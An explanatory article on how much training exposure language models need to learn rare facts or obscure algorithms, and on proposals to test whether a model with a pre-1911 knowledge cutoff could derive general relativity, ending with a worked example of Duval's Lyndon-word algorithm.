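# Whether large language models could learn an obscure algorithm from one exposure or derive general relativity from earlier knowledge

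## The two questions, and what "one-shot" and "derive" mean

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it by running an enormous collection of documents through a network of adjustable numbers. The largest models are trained on much of the public internet and many books, and they usually answer correctly on well-documented subjects. Researchers disagree about how well they perform on subjects that the documents barely cover.

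The first question is whether a model can carry out an obscure algorithm, meaning a step-by-step procedure that its training documents describe once or not at all. The second is whether a model could reach general relativity if it had read only what physicists wrote beforehand. Albert Einstein completed this theory of gravity in 1915. In it, matter curves space and time, and falling bodies follow the curvature. The second task is far harder, but in both, the less of the answer a model has seen, the more it must supply by generalising from other things. A single document may contain the whole algorithm, so that the model only has to retain and apply it, whereas the earlier physics documents contain material for building general relativity but not the theory itself.

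### Training, prompts and cutoffs

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more probable. In symbols, training reduces the quantity

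$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights. No part of this process files a document away for later. A passage leaves a trace only by shifting the weights, and the small shift from a passage that occurs once competes with the shifts from trillions of other tokens.

When training ends, the weights normally stay as they are. Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science, medicine, drug discovery* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, describing today's systems as "kind of frozen" once developers have trained them. A user can still give the model new information in the prompt, the text it receives at the time of use. Researchers call the use of such information in-context learning. It does not change the weights, and its effect ends when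 the prompt is gone. A model may therefore follow a procedure pasted into the prompt but be unable to produce it when given only its name.

However, a model can write fluently about a subject even when its weights hold no information on it. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, a 2026 paper on a model trained on classical Chinese, reports that when the researchers asked the model to explain "the internet", it produced flawless classical prose about manufacturing quotas, in the style of Qing dynasty officials.

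After pretraining, developers train the model further on a smaller scale, which is called post-training. They show it sample conversations, reward answers that human judges prefer and, in mathematics and programming, reward answers that an automatic checker can confirm. Many recent models also write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. These steps add no outside facts, but they can help the model draw conclusions from the facts it already has. For example, a model that cannot recall an algorithm may be able to rebuild it by working through a small case.

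A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its developers intend the training data to contain no text. For most models, the cutoff reflects when the developers collected the data. The relativity test depends mainly on the cutoff, because a model trained on a 1920 textbook proves little by writing out Einstein's equations. Leakage, meaning information about the answer that reaches the model through training data, prompts, post-training or graders, can undermine the test. A scanned book may carry the wrong date, or an old text may come with a modern preface. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on an article in *Nature*, describes a model with a supposed cutoff of 1930 that could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Post-training can also leak information, because the people who write the sample conversations know what was discovered later.

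It would be much cheaper to take an ordinary model and disguise the problem. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, does this by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary. The model's weights still contain the answer, though, and a disguise may not be enough to stop the model recognising relativity. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a model had to tell which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation, across three historical episodes and two constructed ones. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when it saw the real names. Its accuracy fell to 48% when every name was replaced, and guessing would give 50%. The exception was the comparison of relativity with Hendrik Lorentz's older ether theory, which the model got right all twelve times even with the names replaced. The paper attributes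 this to the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$, which is recognisable whatever one calls the symbols.

### Three meanings of "one-shot"

People use "one-shot" to mean three things. Suppose a hobbyist's web page describes the Harrow sort, a way of sorting playing cards, and no other document mentions it.

For the question about obscure algorithms, the most important sense of "one-shot" is *learned from one training exposure*, where an exposure is one occurrence of a fact or method in the text a model is trained on. The web page was in the training data, and a user now asks for a Harrow sort of seven cards without explaining the method, so the procedure has to come from the model's weights.

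In research on prompting, one-shot usually means learned from one example in the prompt. The user shows each step of sorting one hand of cards, then gives the model another hand to sort. This meaning applies whether or not the web page was in the model's training data. A model can copy the form of an example without understanding why each step is valid, and a result that looks right may hide this. *When a Language Model Learns to Derive Gravity*, a forum post, raises a related concern about the Hell–Thiele pipeline, a system in which a language model does derivations in gravitational theory. The pipeline has no step that checks a result against deeper physical conditions, so the model can pass a test while breaking the principles that make the theory meaningful.

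In everyday use, "one-shot" means *done correctly at the first attempt*. Here the user may paste in the complete description of the Harrow sort, but only the first answer counts. Published scores often follow a looser rule. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that one leading model scored 94.4% "pass@4" on the 54 problems that researchers at Yale University and elsewhere retained from a physics benchmark after an audit. Pass@4 gives credit for a problem if at least one of four attempts is right. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the score would be $1-(1-p)^4$, and a model that was right only half the time would score about 94%. This calculation shows how much the two measures can differ, but it can't estimate that model's first-try score, because real problems vary in difficulty and attempts at the same problem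 resemble one another.

If the training data never mention an algorithm, a model cannot learn it one-shot from training and must take the method from the prompt or reinvent it. The same holds for general relativity if the training data end before the theory was published. Requiring the model to derive the theory on its first attempt would also hold it to a stricter standard than Einstein met. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes his equations of 1915 as the end of a decade's effort.

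### What "derive general relativity" could mean

To derive a result in mathematics is to deduce it from stated premises, but Einstein also had to find the premises. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, bases his argument on this difference, separating deduction from abduction, which is inference to a hypothesis that would explain an observation. He concedes that a modern LLM could plausibly do the deductive work if given Einstein's assumptions, but denies that it could arrive at those assumptions itself. Other researchers may reject that denial and still accept the distinction, because "the model derived general relativity" could describe achievements of very different sizes.

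**Stating the equivalence principle when led to it.** The principle holds that a uniform gravitational field and uniform acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Einstein illustrated it with a person in a closed lift who feels the floor press against their feet but cannot tell whether the lift is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. A questioner who describes the lift and asks what the passenger can conclude has already supplied most of the reasoning.

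**Proposing the principle unprompted.** Newton's mechanics contains two kinds of mass. Inertial mass $m_i$ measures how strongly a body resists acceleration, and gravitational mass $m_g$ measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. A body in a gravitational field of strength $g$ therefore accelerates at

$$a = \frac{m_g}{m_i}\, g,$$

and all bodies fall alike only if the ratio is the same for all of them. Experiments showed that it was, but Newton's theory gave no reason. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) counts it among the strengths of general relativity that the theory explains this coincidence. To propose the principle unprompted, a model would have to pick out the equality as something in need of explanation, among thousands of other facts that physicists had simply accepted. The cutoff matters a great deal here. Einstein had published the equivalence principle by 1907, so a model with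 a cutoff of 1911 might just have read it.

**Choosing curved spacetime.** The lift thought experiment does not show that spacetime is curved. The further idea is to stop treating gravity as a force and describe spacetime by a metric $g_{\mu\nu}$, a set of ten functions that fix the interval between neighbouring events through $ds^2 = g_{\mu\nu}\,dx^\mu dx^\nu$. Freely falling bodies then follow the straightest paths that this geometry allows. *The Coherence Principle* scores theories by their fit with principles that physicists have already validated. For the physics of about 1900, those include absolute time and Euclidean space, so the paper argues that general relativity would have looked very unlikely then, whereas the principles accepted by 1915 would have favoured it. A language model does not perform this calculation, but to derive general relativity, a model trained to find old text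 probable may well have to produce something that the old text makes improbable.

**Writing the correct field equations.** These relate the curvature of spacetime to matter and energy:

$$R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2} R\, g_{\mu\nu} = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\, T_{\mu\nu}.$$

The left side describes curvature, and the right side describes energy and momentum. A good general idea is not enough to get the equations right. Without the second term on the left, for instance, they generally conflict with the conservation of energy and momentum. Graders would also have to decide which version to accept. *Continually self-improving AI* recounts that in 1917 Einstein added a term with a free parameter, the cosmological constant, to allow for a universe that neither expands nor contracts. A model should not fail for including that term.

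**Computing Mercury's orbit from the equations.** Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, and after astronomers had allowed for the pull of the other planets, about 43 arcseconds per century remained (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The anomaly had been known since Urbain Le Verrier's work of 1859. For a small body orbiting the Sun, the field equations give an extra turn per orbit of

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1-e^2)},$$

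where $M$ is the Sun's mass, $a$ is half the long axis of the orbit and $e$ measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to about 0.10 arcseconds, and some 415 orbits a century bring it to 43. A model with an early cutoff could have read about the discrepancy and worked backwards to it. What impressed physicists, as Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) emphasises, was that the number came out of the theory with nothing adjusted to fit. A safer check would be the bending of starlight that passes close to the Sun, for which general relativity gives twice the Newtonian value and which astronomers first measured in 1919.

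The steps are in the order in which the theory was built, and later steps are not necessarily harder. The Mercury calculation is a deduction from the field equations, so a model given those equations might manage it without being able to take any of the earlier steps.

### Where the Einstein test came from

The Einstein test is the proposal to train a model on knowledge from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, proposed a similar test in *The Einstein AI model* in March 2025. He complained that existing benchmarks only measure whether AI can answer questions whose answers people already know. He thought current training produced models that were like obedient students, and that a scientific revolution requires someone to ask whether everybody is wrong. He suggested testing a model on a recent discovery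 that it should not yet know, "a modern equivalent of special relativity", to see whether it would start asking the right questions. Wolf's version can use an existing model, but it needs a discovery of the right size made after that model's training cutoff.

Hassabis put the idea in historical form at the All-In Summit in September 2025. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), he proposed giving a modern system a knowledge cutoff of 1901 and seeing whether it could come up with special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. Special relativity preceded general relativity and covers space, time and light, but not gravity. Hassabis also asked whether an AI system could invent a game as beautiful as Go, and not merely a new strategy for playing it. Wolf drew the same comparison in his essay, and Fortune (2025) reported that he repeated it in June 2025.

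By February 2026 Hassabis had moved to the harder theory, general relativity, with a cutoff of "say 1911". He offered the test as a criterion for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans. Accounts differ on where he said this, and he most likely said it twice. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) places the remarks at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Nearly identical sentences appear in IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), the transcript of a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), which relies on news agencies, reports that he made the proposal in New Delhi on Wednesday the 18th, in somewhat different words. In the IISc transcript he adds that today's systems clearly could not pass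 and that success is still a few years away.

Unlike these remarks, *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026), published in the May issue of the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, outlines a test procedure. The developers first submit their system's design and training procedure to a testing team. An expert committee chooses the breakthrough only after this submission, so that nobody can tune the system to it in advance. The committee then collects only the knowledge available up to the breakthrough. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test. The testers next direct the system to problems that were open at the time.

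From then on the experts act as research assistants. They provide any experimental result the system requests, as long as the data existed or scientists of the period could have obtained them. If the experiment was beyond the apparatus of the day, they tell the system, which may then design another approach that the experts must arrange to have carried out. This gives the system a considerable advantage over a model that can only reread old books. The run ends when the system claims success, keeps giving a wrong answer or gives up.

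Benrimoh and colleagues warn that the opening guidance should not be a "guiding hand" that highlights what only hindsight shows to be important, yet one of their own examples seems to do this. For special relativity, they would have the system explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. No experiment had shown this effect by 1905, and Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell first measured it directly in 1938, so asking the system to explain it gives away part of the theory. Benrimoh and colleagues also leave open how much time and computing the system may use and how many breakthroughs it must reproduce, and they acknowledge that keeping later information out of the data would be a serious difficulty.

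Definitions of success also differ. Benrimoh and colleagues require a solution formally equivalent to the historical one, or better, which for general relativity means at least the field equations. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a more lenient version of the 1911 test, in which the testers supply the observations and consistency constraints and look for principles similar to Einstein's original insights. A model that proposed the equivalence principle and curved spacetime but never found the field equations could pass this version while failing Benrimoh and colleagues' standard.

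## How often a model must see something in training to learn it

A model usually has to see a fact many times before it can state it. To estimate how many, some researchers count how often a fact occurs in real training data and question models trained on those data. Others invent facts, insert them into the training text a chosen number of times and measure what the model retains. Nearly all of this work uses short facts, which have a single right answer and are easy to grade. An algorithm is more complex than a short fact, but these measurements still give an idea of what a model retains in its weights after one exposure.

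### Counting documents in real training data

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of the questions correctly when around 10 documents were relevant, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The rare questions were not inherently harder. On a similar set, human annotators who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

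To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the training data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, both versions did about equally badly, so the first version had learned very little from a handful of documents that the test could detect.

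These counts can be too high or too low. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of their relevant documents by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it. Ten relevant documents may therefore amount to three or four real exposures. Searching for exact wording can instead miss exposures. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that a widely used search index treats a sentence reprinted with a different quotation mark as a different sentence. The index also omits the last stage of pretraining for one family of models. If a search finds one copy of an algorithm, the model therefore saw it at least once, and possibly several times.

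Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and extended the line. The line reached human accuracy at more than $10^{18}$ parameters (their introduction gives $10^{15}$). The larger figure is almost seven orders of magnitude beyond the biggest model they measured, so it's a weak basis for a forecast. A much simpler remedy was to put the right Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt. This raised accuracy most on the questions about rare facts, and accuracy on them was no longer lower than on questions about common ones.

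### Invented facts and controlled exposures

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) avoided the counting problem by generating biographies of invented people. They measured the information in each biography in bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities carries $\log_2 67{,}200 \approx 16$ bits. Adding a birth city, university, degree subject and employer brings the total to about 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

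GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects later estimates that range from 2 to 4 bits. Limited capacity therefore doesn't prevent a large model from storing an obscure algorithm. A 3,000-character page takes up about 24,000 bits uncompressed, while a trillion-parameter model could hold trillions.

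The surrounding text matters more. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with "junk" text in a ratio of one to seven, the models' capacity for biographical facts fell by a factor of 20 for facts seen 100 times, but by only 1.3 for facts seen 1,000 times. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2. A model may therefore learn an algorithm better from a reputable site than from the same description on a neglected page. But these figures can't simply be extrapolated from 100 exposures to one.

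A more recent paper, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), reports a similar curve for 360-million-parameter models trained on invented facts. Their accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) included a test of single exposure. The researchers continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, on its original data, adding short passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either verbatim or paraphrased. At every step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct words in test sentences.

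Each exposure raised that probability at once, and it then declined as the model trained on other text. If $R(t)$ is the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak, the decline roughly followed

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\!\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right).$$

The model therefore loses the same share of the original gain each time the elapsed training doubles. Repeating identical passages produced a larger gain than paraphrasing them, but the model also forgot them faster. For one version with 7 billion parameters, $a$ for the exact wording was 0.25 with identical passages and 0.21 with paraphrased ones. By the end of the measurements, the remaining gains were similar.

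Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold" from this. If the interval between exposures is so long that each gain disappears before the next exposure, the gains never add up, however long the training lasts. For a fact that occurs only once, what remains depends on how large the first gain was and how much training follows it. A model should therefore retain more from a page near the end of training than from one near the beginning. The threshold is an extrapolation from the fitted line, and Chang and colleagues expect it to differ between kinds of fact, partly according to how many related facts the data contain. They also found that the 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than a 1-billion-parameter model, whereas longer pretraining of the same model did not increase the gain.

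### Larger models

The leading developers don't publish their training data, so researchers who test the largest models need a substitute for exposure counts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, used the size of the scholarly literature. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of works to subjects with fewer than 50, and checked the references automatically. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the quality of the references with

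$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variance.

The formula implies that a larger model can make up for a rarer subject. On the steep part of the curve, ten times as many parameters added about 0.22 to the score within the Llama family, and ten times as much literature added about 0.08 across families. By that rough comparison, a tenfold increase in size compensates for a topic being several hundred times rarer. This is much more encouraging than Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation, but the test was also easier. Each model chose which ten references to give, so even in an obscure field it could name the best-known papers. The result is therefore weak evidence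 of whether a model would remember a particular paper that few others cite.

Rare facts on which sources disagree are a harder test. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests whether 32 models can give every documented account of such a fact. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so in 5.48% of cases on average, and the best model with over a trillion parameters did so in 52.38%. The three strongest models almost always gave at least one verified answer. So the largest models retain a good deal about rare subjects, but their knowledge is often incomplete. None of this shows that they learned anything from one exposure, since a rare fact may still appear on dozens of web pages.

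### Stored facts that a model cannot use

A model may have a fact stored in its weights and still answer a question about it wrongly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then asked it to complete the statement or answer a direct question about it. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's graded answers to either task were right. They counted it as known if the model passed the same threshold on each of four differently worded questions without the article.

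GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet could not recall 25–33% of them when the researchers stopped the models from writing intermediate steps. Popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 points in recall. Writing intermediate steps let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly. This suggests that some of the failures earlier studies attributed to missing knowledge were failures to retrieve it. However, the storage test gives the model more help than a typical question would, because someone who asks for an algorithm by name does not supply the page that described it.

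Whether a model can recall a fact depends partly on the direction of the question. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model may correctly say that the rock band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Because a model learns to predict what comes next, a sentence that begins with Oasis mainly teaches it to recall the club from the band. Calderon and colleagues found that models had no such disadvantage when they only had to recognise the answer in a multiple-choice list. The same problem could affect an algorithm. A page that names the Harrow sort, the invented card-sorting method, and then lists its steps teaches a model to recall the procedure from the name, but a user who describes the problem and asks for a suitable method needs the model to recall the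 method from the problem.

Varied wording helps a model use a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated statement with training on varied examples of the same fact, in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Models trained on the repeated statement were approximately right 26–28 percentage points more often than they were exactly right. Models trained on varied examples gave more exact answers when they had to apply the fact, combine it with something else or reason about a counterfactual case, even when the training included no worked applications.

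A developer can produce such variety from one rare document by having another model rewrite it. Allen-Zhu and Li did this in one of their datasets, where a language model wrote each biography 40 times, so 25 passes through the data gave 1,000 exposures. A model trained this way learns from one source, but through many exposures. Someone must also choose the document beforehand, and if the rewriting model gets a step of an algorithm wrong, it can repeat the mistake in every version.

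Combining facts is harder than recalling them. Chang and colleagues tested models on invented passages they had been trained on. The probability of the correct words rose less when a test sentence drew on several sentences of a passage than when it repeated or paraphrased one, although the gain also tended to fade more slowly. In 2024 Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught models pairs of invented facts, with each fact in a separate document. On questions that needed both facts, the models did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, but they could combine the facts if they wrote out the intermediate step. A model must retrieve the first fact before it can look up the second, and writing the first one down puts it into the context, where the second retrieval can use it. The ingredients of relativity were scattered across many papers, which suggests giving a historical-text model,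 one trained only on text from before a chosen date, room for intermediate steps when testing it.

### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

A fact that occurs exactly once in the training data is a monofact. The proportion of monofacts also gives an estimate of how much the training data have missed. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next observation is something new at

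$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{n_1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of observations and $n_1$ is the number of things seen exactly once. Suppose a model reads 1,000 documents, each giving one person's birthday, and 200 of these people appear in only one document. The estimate is 200/1,000, or 20%. To see why, remove one document at random. There is a 20% chance that it concerned one of those 200 people, in which case the other 999 documents never mentioned them. The next document is in much the same position as the one removed.

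The reasoning assumes that observations are independent, but in real text they are not. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* (1996) tested the estimate on word sequences in news text, found deviations and suggested that they arose because language is "clumpy". An obscure term may occur twelve times in one article and nowhere else, so counting occurrences would make it look well known.

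*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) connected the estimate with hallucination, the production of false statements. Its theorem applies to calibrated models. A model is calibrated, roughly, if the statements it gives a certain probability have that probability on average in the source of its training documents. If 20% of the documents in that source contain birthdays absent from the training set, about 20% of a calibrated model's output must also contain birthdays it has not seen. The model has no way to distinguish right dates from wrong ones, and far more dates are wrong than right, so nearly all of that output will be false.

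In the notation of Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ and reads

$$f(\mathcal{H}) \;\geq\; \hat{\mu} \;-\; \mathrm{CE} \;-\; \frac{3e^{-m}}{\delta} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $f(\mathcal{H})$ is the share of the model's output that is false, CE is its calibration error, and $m$ grows with the ratio of false statements to true ones. If the monofact rate is 20%, the calibration error is 5%, $\delta = 0.05$, and there are a million documents and enough possible falsehoods to make the term with $m$ negligible, the model must hallucinate at least about 14.5% of the time. With only 1,000 documents, the last term is about 17%, so the bound is negative and doesn't rule out a hallucination rate of zero.

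The theorem rests on four assumptions about the data: each document contains one statement, no document contains a falsehood, false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. The last assumption suits birthdays, because other people's birthdays give no clue to a stranger's, but not arithmetic, where a person who knows the rules can judge a sum that nobody has written down before.

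The theorem is compatible with perfect learning from one exposure, because the hallucinations it predicts need not concern facts the model saw once. To show that the bound cannot be made much stronger, Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that memorises every fact in its training data, monofacts included, and still produces falsehoods at close to the predicted rate. Its errors concern facts it never saw, and the number of monofacts indicates how many of those there are.

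The bound also depends on calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) showed this with simple models that predict a word from the few words before it. As the share of monofacts (facts that appear only once in training) rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models overconfident about what they had already seen, which in some cases cut hallucination by half.

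### From hallucination to discovery

Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions no system could discover anything. A discovery is a true statement absent from the training data, and if all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model has no basis for ranking the true ones above the false ones. They divide statements into three bands. The observed band holds the statements in the training data. The candidate band, or "frontier", holds unseen statements that the data make plausible but do not settle, each with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. The arbitrary band holds the rest, where Kalai and Vempala's assumption still applies. In the physics of 1905, for example, the unexplained 43 arcseconds in Mercury's motion would be observed. The claim that gravity bends light might be a candidate, and a claim about the exact weight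 of an imaginary moon would be arbitrary.

Because candidates can be false, a model that explores them will make mistakes as well as discoveries. If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model should produce one falsehood for each discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues then prove an upper and a lower bound on the expected share of output that consists of discoveries. Leaving out the terms for calibration, sparsity and sample size, these are

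$$\alpha\,(1-\rho)\,\hat{\mu} \;\leq\; \text{discovery} \;\leq\; \beta\,\hat{\mu},$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of the model's unseen output that falls in the arbitrary band. The proof also requires the model's probabilities to keep candidates apart from observed statements.

Both bounds rise with the monofact rate, but this alone doesn't establish Uzunoglu and colleagues' conclusion that monofacts drive discovery. If $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, discoveries can make up from 0.2% to 10% of the output at a monofact rate of 20%, and from 0.4% to 20% at a rate of 40%. A model's share of discoveries could therefore fall from 10% to 0.4% while the monofact rate doubled, without breaking either bound. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are hard to estimate in practice.

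A high monofact rate in a random sample suggests that much remains unseen. But the rate doesn't show how much is missing from the wider world if researchers select training examples to raise it, as they did in these experiments. In one experiment, models received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and an anonymised description of a crystal, and had to name the exact compound. A "monofact" here was a set of elements that occurred in only one training example, a much broader category than a single statement.

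With 16 attempts per problem, one model found 21.3% of the compounds when none of its training examples were monofacts and 27.8% when all were. Every compound came from a database release after the model's knowledge cutoff. The rise appeared in two model families and in a second task on DNA sequences, so it is probably real. It disappeared when the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, which also increased calibration error, as expected from their theory.

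Other explanations remain possible. To rule out the effect of variety, Uzunoglu and colleagues kept 10,000 examples spread over 5,000 sets of elements and changed only the share of monofacts. Discovery still increased with that share. But at a monofact rate of 0% every set had two examples, while at 40% there were 4,000 sets with one example and 1,000 sets with six. The models might have benefited from the extra examples of those 1,000 sets. The newer compounds also differed considerably from the training data, and Uzunoglu and colleagues accept that their theorem may not hold for such compounds. At every monofact rate, 98–99% of the output on these compounds was unseen. Only the share of correct output changed, which the theorem doesn't explain. The experiments do support the more modest conclusion that, for a fixed amount of training, a wide range of single cases can prepare a model for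 new cases better than repeated ones.

It is less clear how this applies to relativity. Naming another compound from its elements and properties is a much smaller step than finding a new principle, and some critics deny that models can form new axioms at all. The three bands also don't account for how hard the reasoning is. Uzunoglu and colleagues call an unseen statement "obvious" if the training data already determine that it is true. By that standard, a theorem that follows from known axioms is obvious even if nobody has proved it in a century of trying. The theory therefore sets no limit on what a model could deduce.

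### Arbitrary facts and methods that can be rebuilt

How much exposure a model needs to learn a fact depends greatly on whether the fact is arbitrary or systematic, a distinction Kalai and Vempala make. An arbitrary fact could just as well have been different, like a stranger's birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. If training has left no trace of the date, the model has one chance in 67,200 of guessing it, and reasoning can't improve those odds. A systematic fact follows from other facts. In the same biographies, everyone works in the city where their employer is headquartered, so a model that has learned the headquarters of all 263 employers can work out the city for someone whose biography never mentions it.

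Most algorithms combine parts a model can work out with parts that are arbitrary. The Harrow sort puts cards in order, and a model that understands sorting can construct a method that does this, test it on seven cards and correct it if it fails, which it can't do with a birthday. But the name is arbitrary, and so is the number of piles if the hobbyist's page specifies four when three or five would have worked as well. A model may need no exposure to the Harrow sort to give a user some way to sort cards, but if the user asks for the Harrow sort by name, the model depends on whatever its weights retained from that single page. If the user also explains what the method is for and gives one worked example, the model has much less to remember.

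The same distinction applies to the physics that Einstein used. No one could have deduced the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit without observations or a theory to predict them, so a model must find the figure in the old texts, preferably many times, to use it as evidence. The field equations had to satisfy requirements that physicists could state and check, such as the conservation of energy and momentum. The more these requirements narrow the possible equations, the less it matters that the training data doesn't contain the equations.

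## Tests with obscure algorithms, rare languages and unfamiliar rules

A model that gives the right output for an obscure algorithm may have recalled the algorithm, worked it out or used a different one. A fair test has to distinguish these three cases, and a short real algorithm can illustrate how.

### A worked example

In 1983 the French computer scientist Jean-Pierre Duval published a method for splitting a string of letters into Lyndon words. A Lyndon word comes alphabetically before each of its shorter endings. For example, "an" is a Lyndon word because it comes before "n", but "banana" is not, because its ending "anana" comes before it. Any string can be split into Lyndon words in exactly one way if no word may come alphabetically after the one to its left. "Banana" splits into "b", "an", "an" and "a".

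Duval's algorithm tracks three positions in the string: $i$, where the uncut part begins; $j$, the next letter to read; and $k$, an earlier letter to compare it with. It starts with $k = i$ and $j = i + 1$, then compares the letters at $j$ and $k$.

- If they are the same, $k$ and $j$ both move forward one place.
- If the letter at $j$ is later in the alphabet, $j$ moves forward and $k$ goes back to $i$.
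- If the letter at $j$ is earlier, or the string has ended, the algorithm cuts off words of length $j - k$, as many as fit completely into the part it has read. It then starts again with what remains.

On "banana", with the letters numbered from 1 to 6, this takes five comparisons:

| $i$ | Comparison | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b (1) with a (2) | a is earlier, so cut off "b" |
| 2 | a (2) with n (3) | n is later, so $k$ goes back to 2 |
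| 2 | a (2) with a (4) | same |
| 2 | n (3) with n (5) | same |
| 2 | a (4) with a (6) | same |
| 2 | end of string, $k = 5$, $j = 7$ | $j - k = 2$, so cut off "an" twice |
| 6 | end of string | cut off "a" |

A model could get the same answer without knowing Duval's method. The last Lyndon word is always the alphabetically earliest ending of the string, so a simpler method is to find that ending, cut it off and repeat. This cuts "a" from "banana", "an" from "banan" and "an" from "ban", leaving "b". The simpler method gives the correct output for every string, so output tests alone could never show that the model hadn't learned Duval's.

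A time limit would distinguish Duval's algorithm from the simpler method. On a string of a million letters "a", Duval's algorithm makes 999,999 comparisons. The simpler method has to check every remaining ending before each cut, which takes at least $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for a string of $n$ letters, or about 500 billion here. At a billion comparisons a second, Duval's algorithm would take a thousandth of a second and the simpler method more than eight minutes. However, a time limit would not rule out other fast methods, such as first sorting all the endings of the string with a suffix array, a data structure that takes much more memory. Graders could therefore limit memory too, or record which letters the program compares and in what order.

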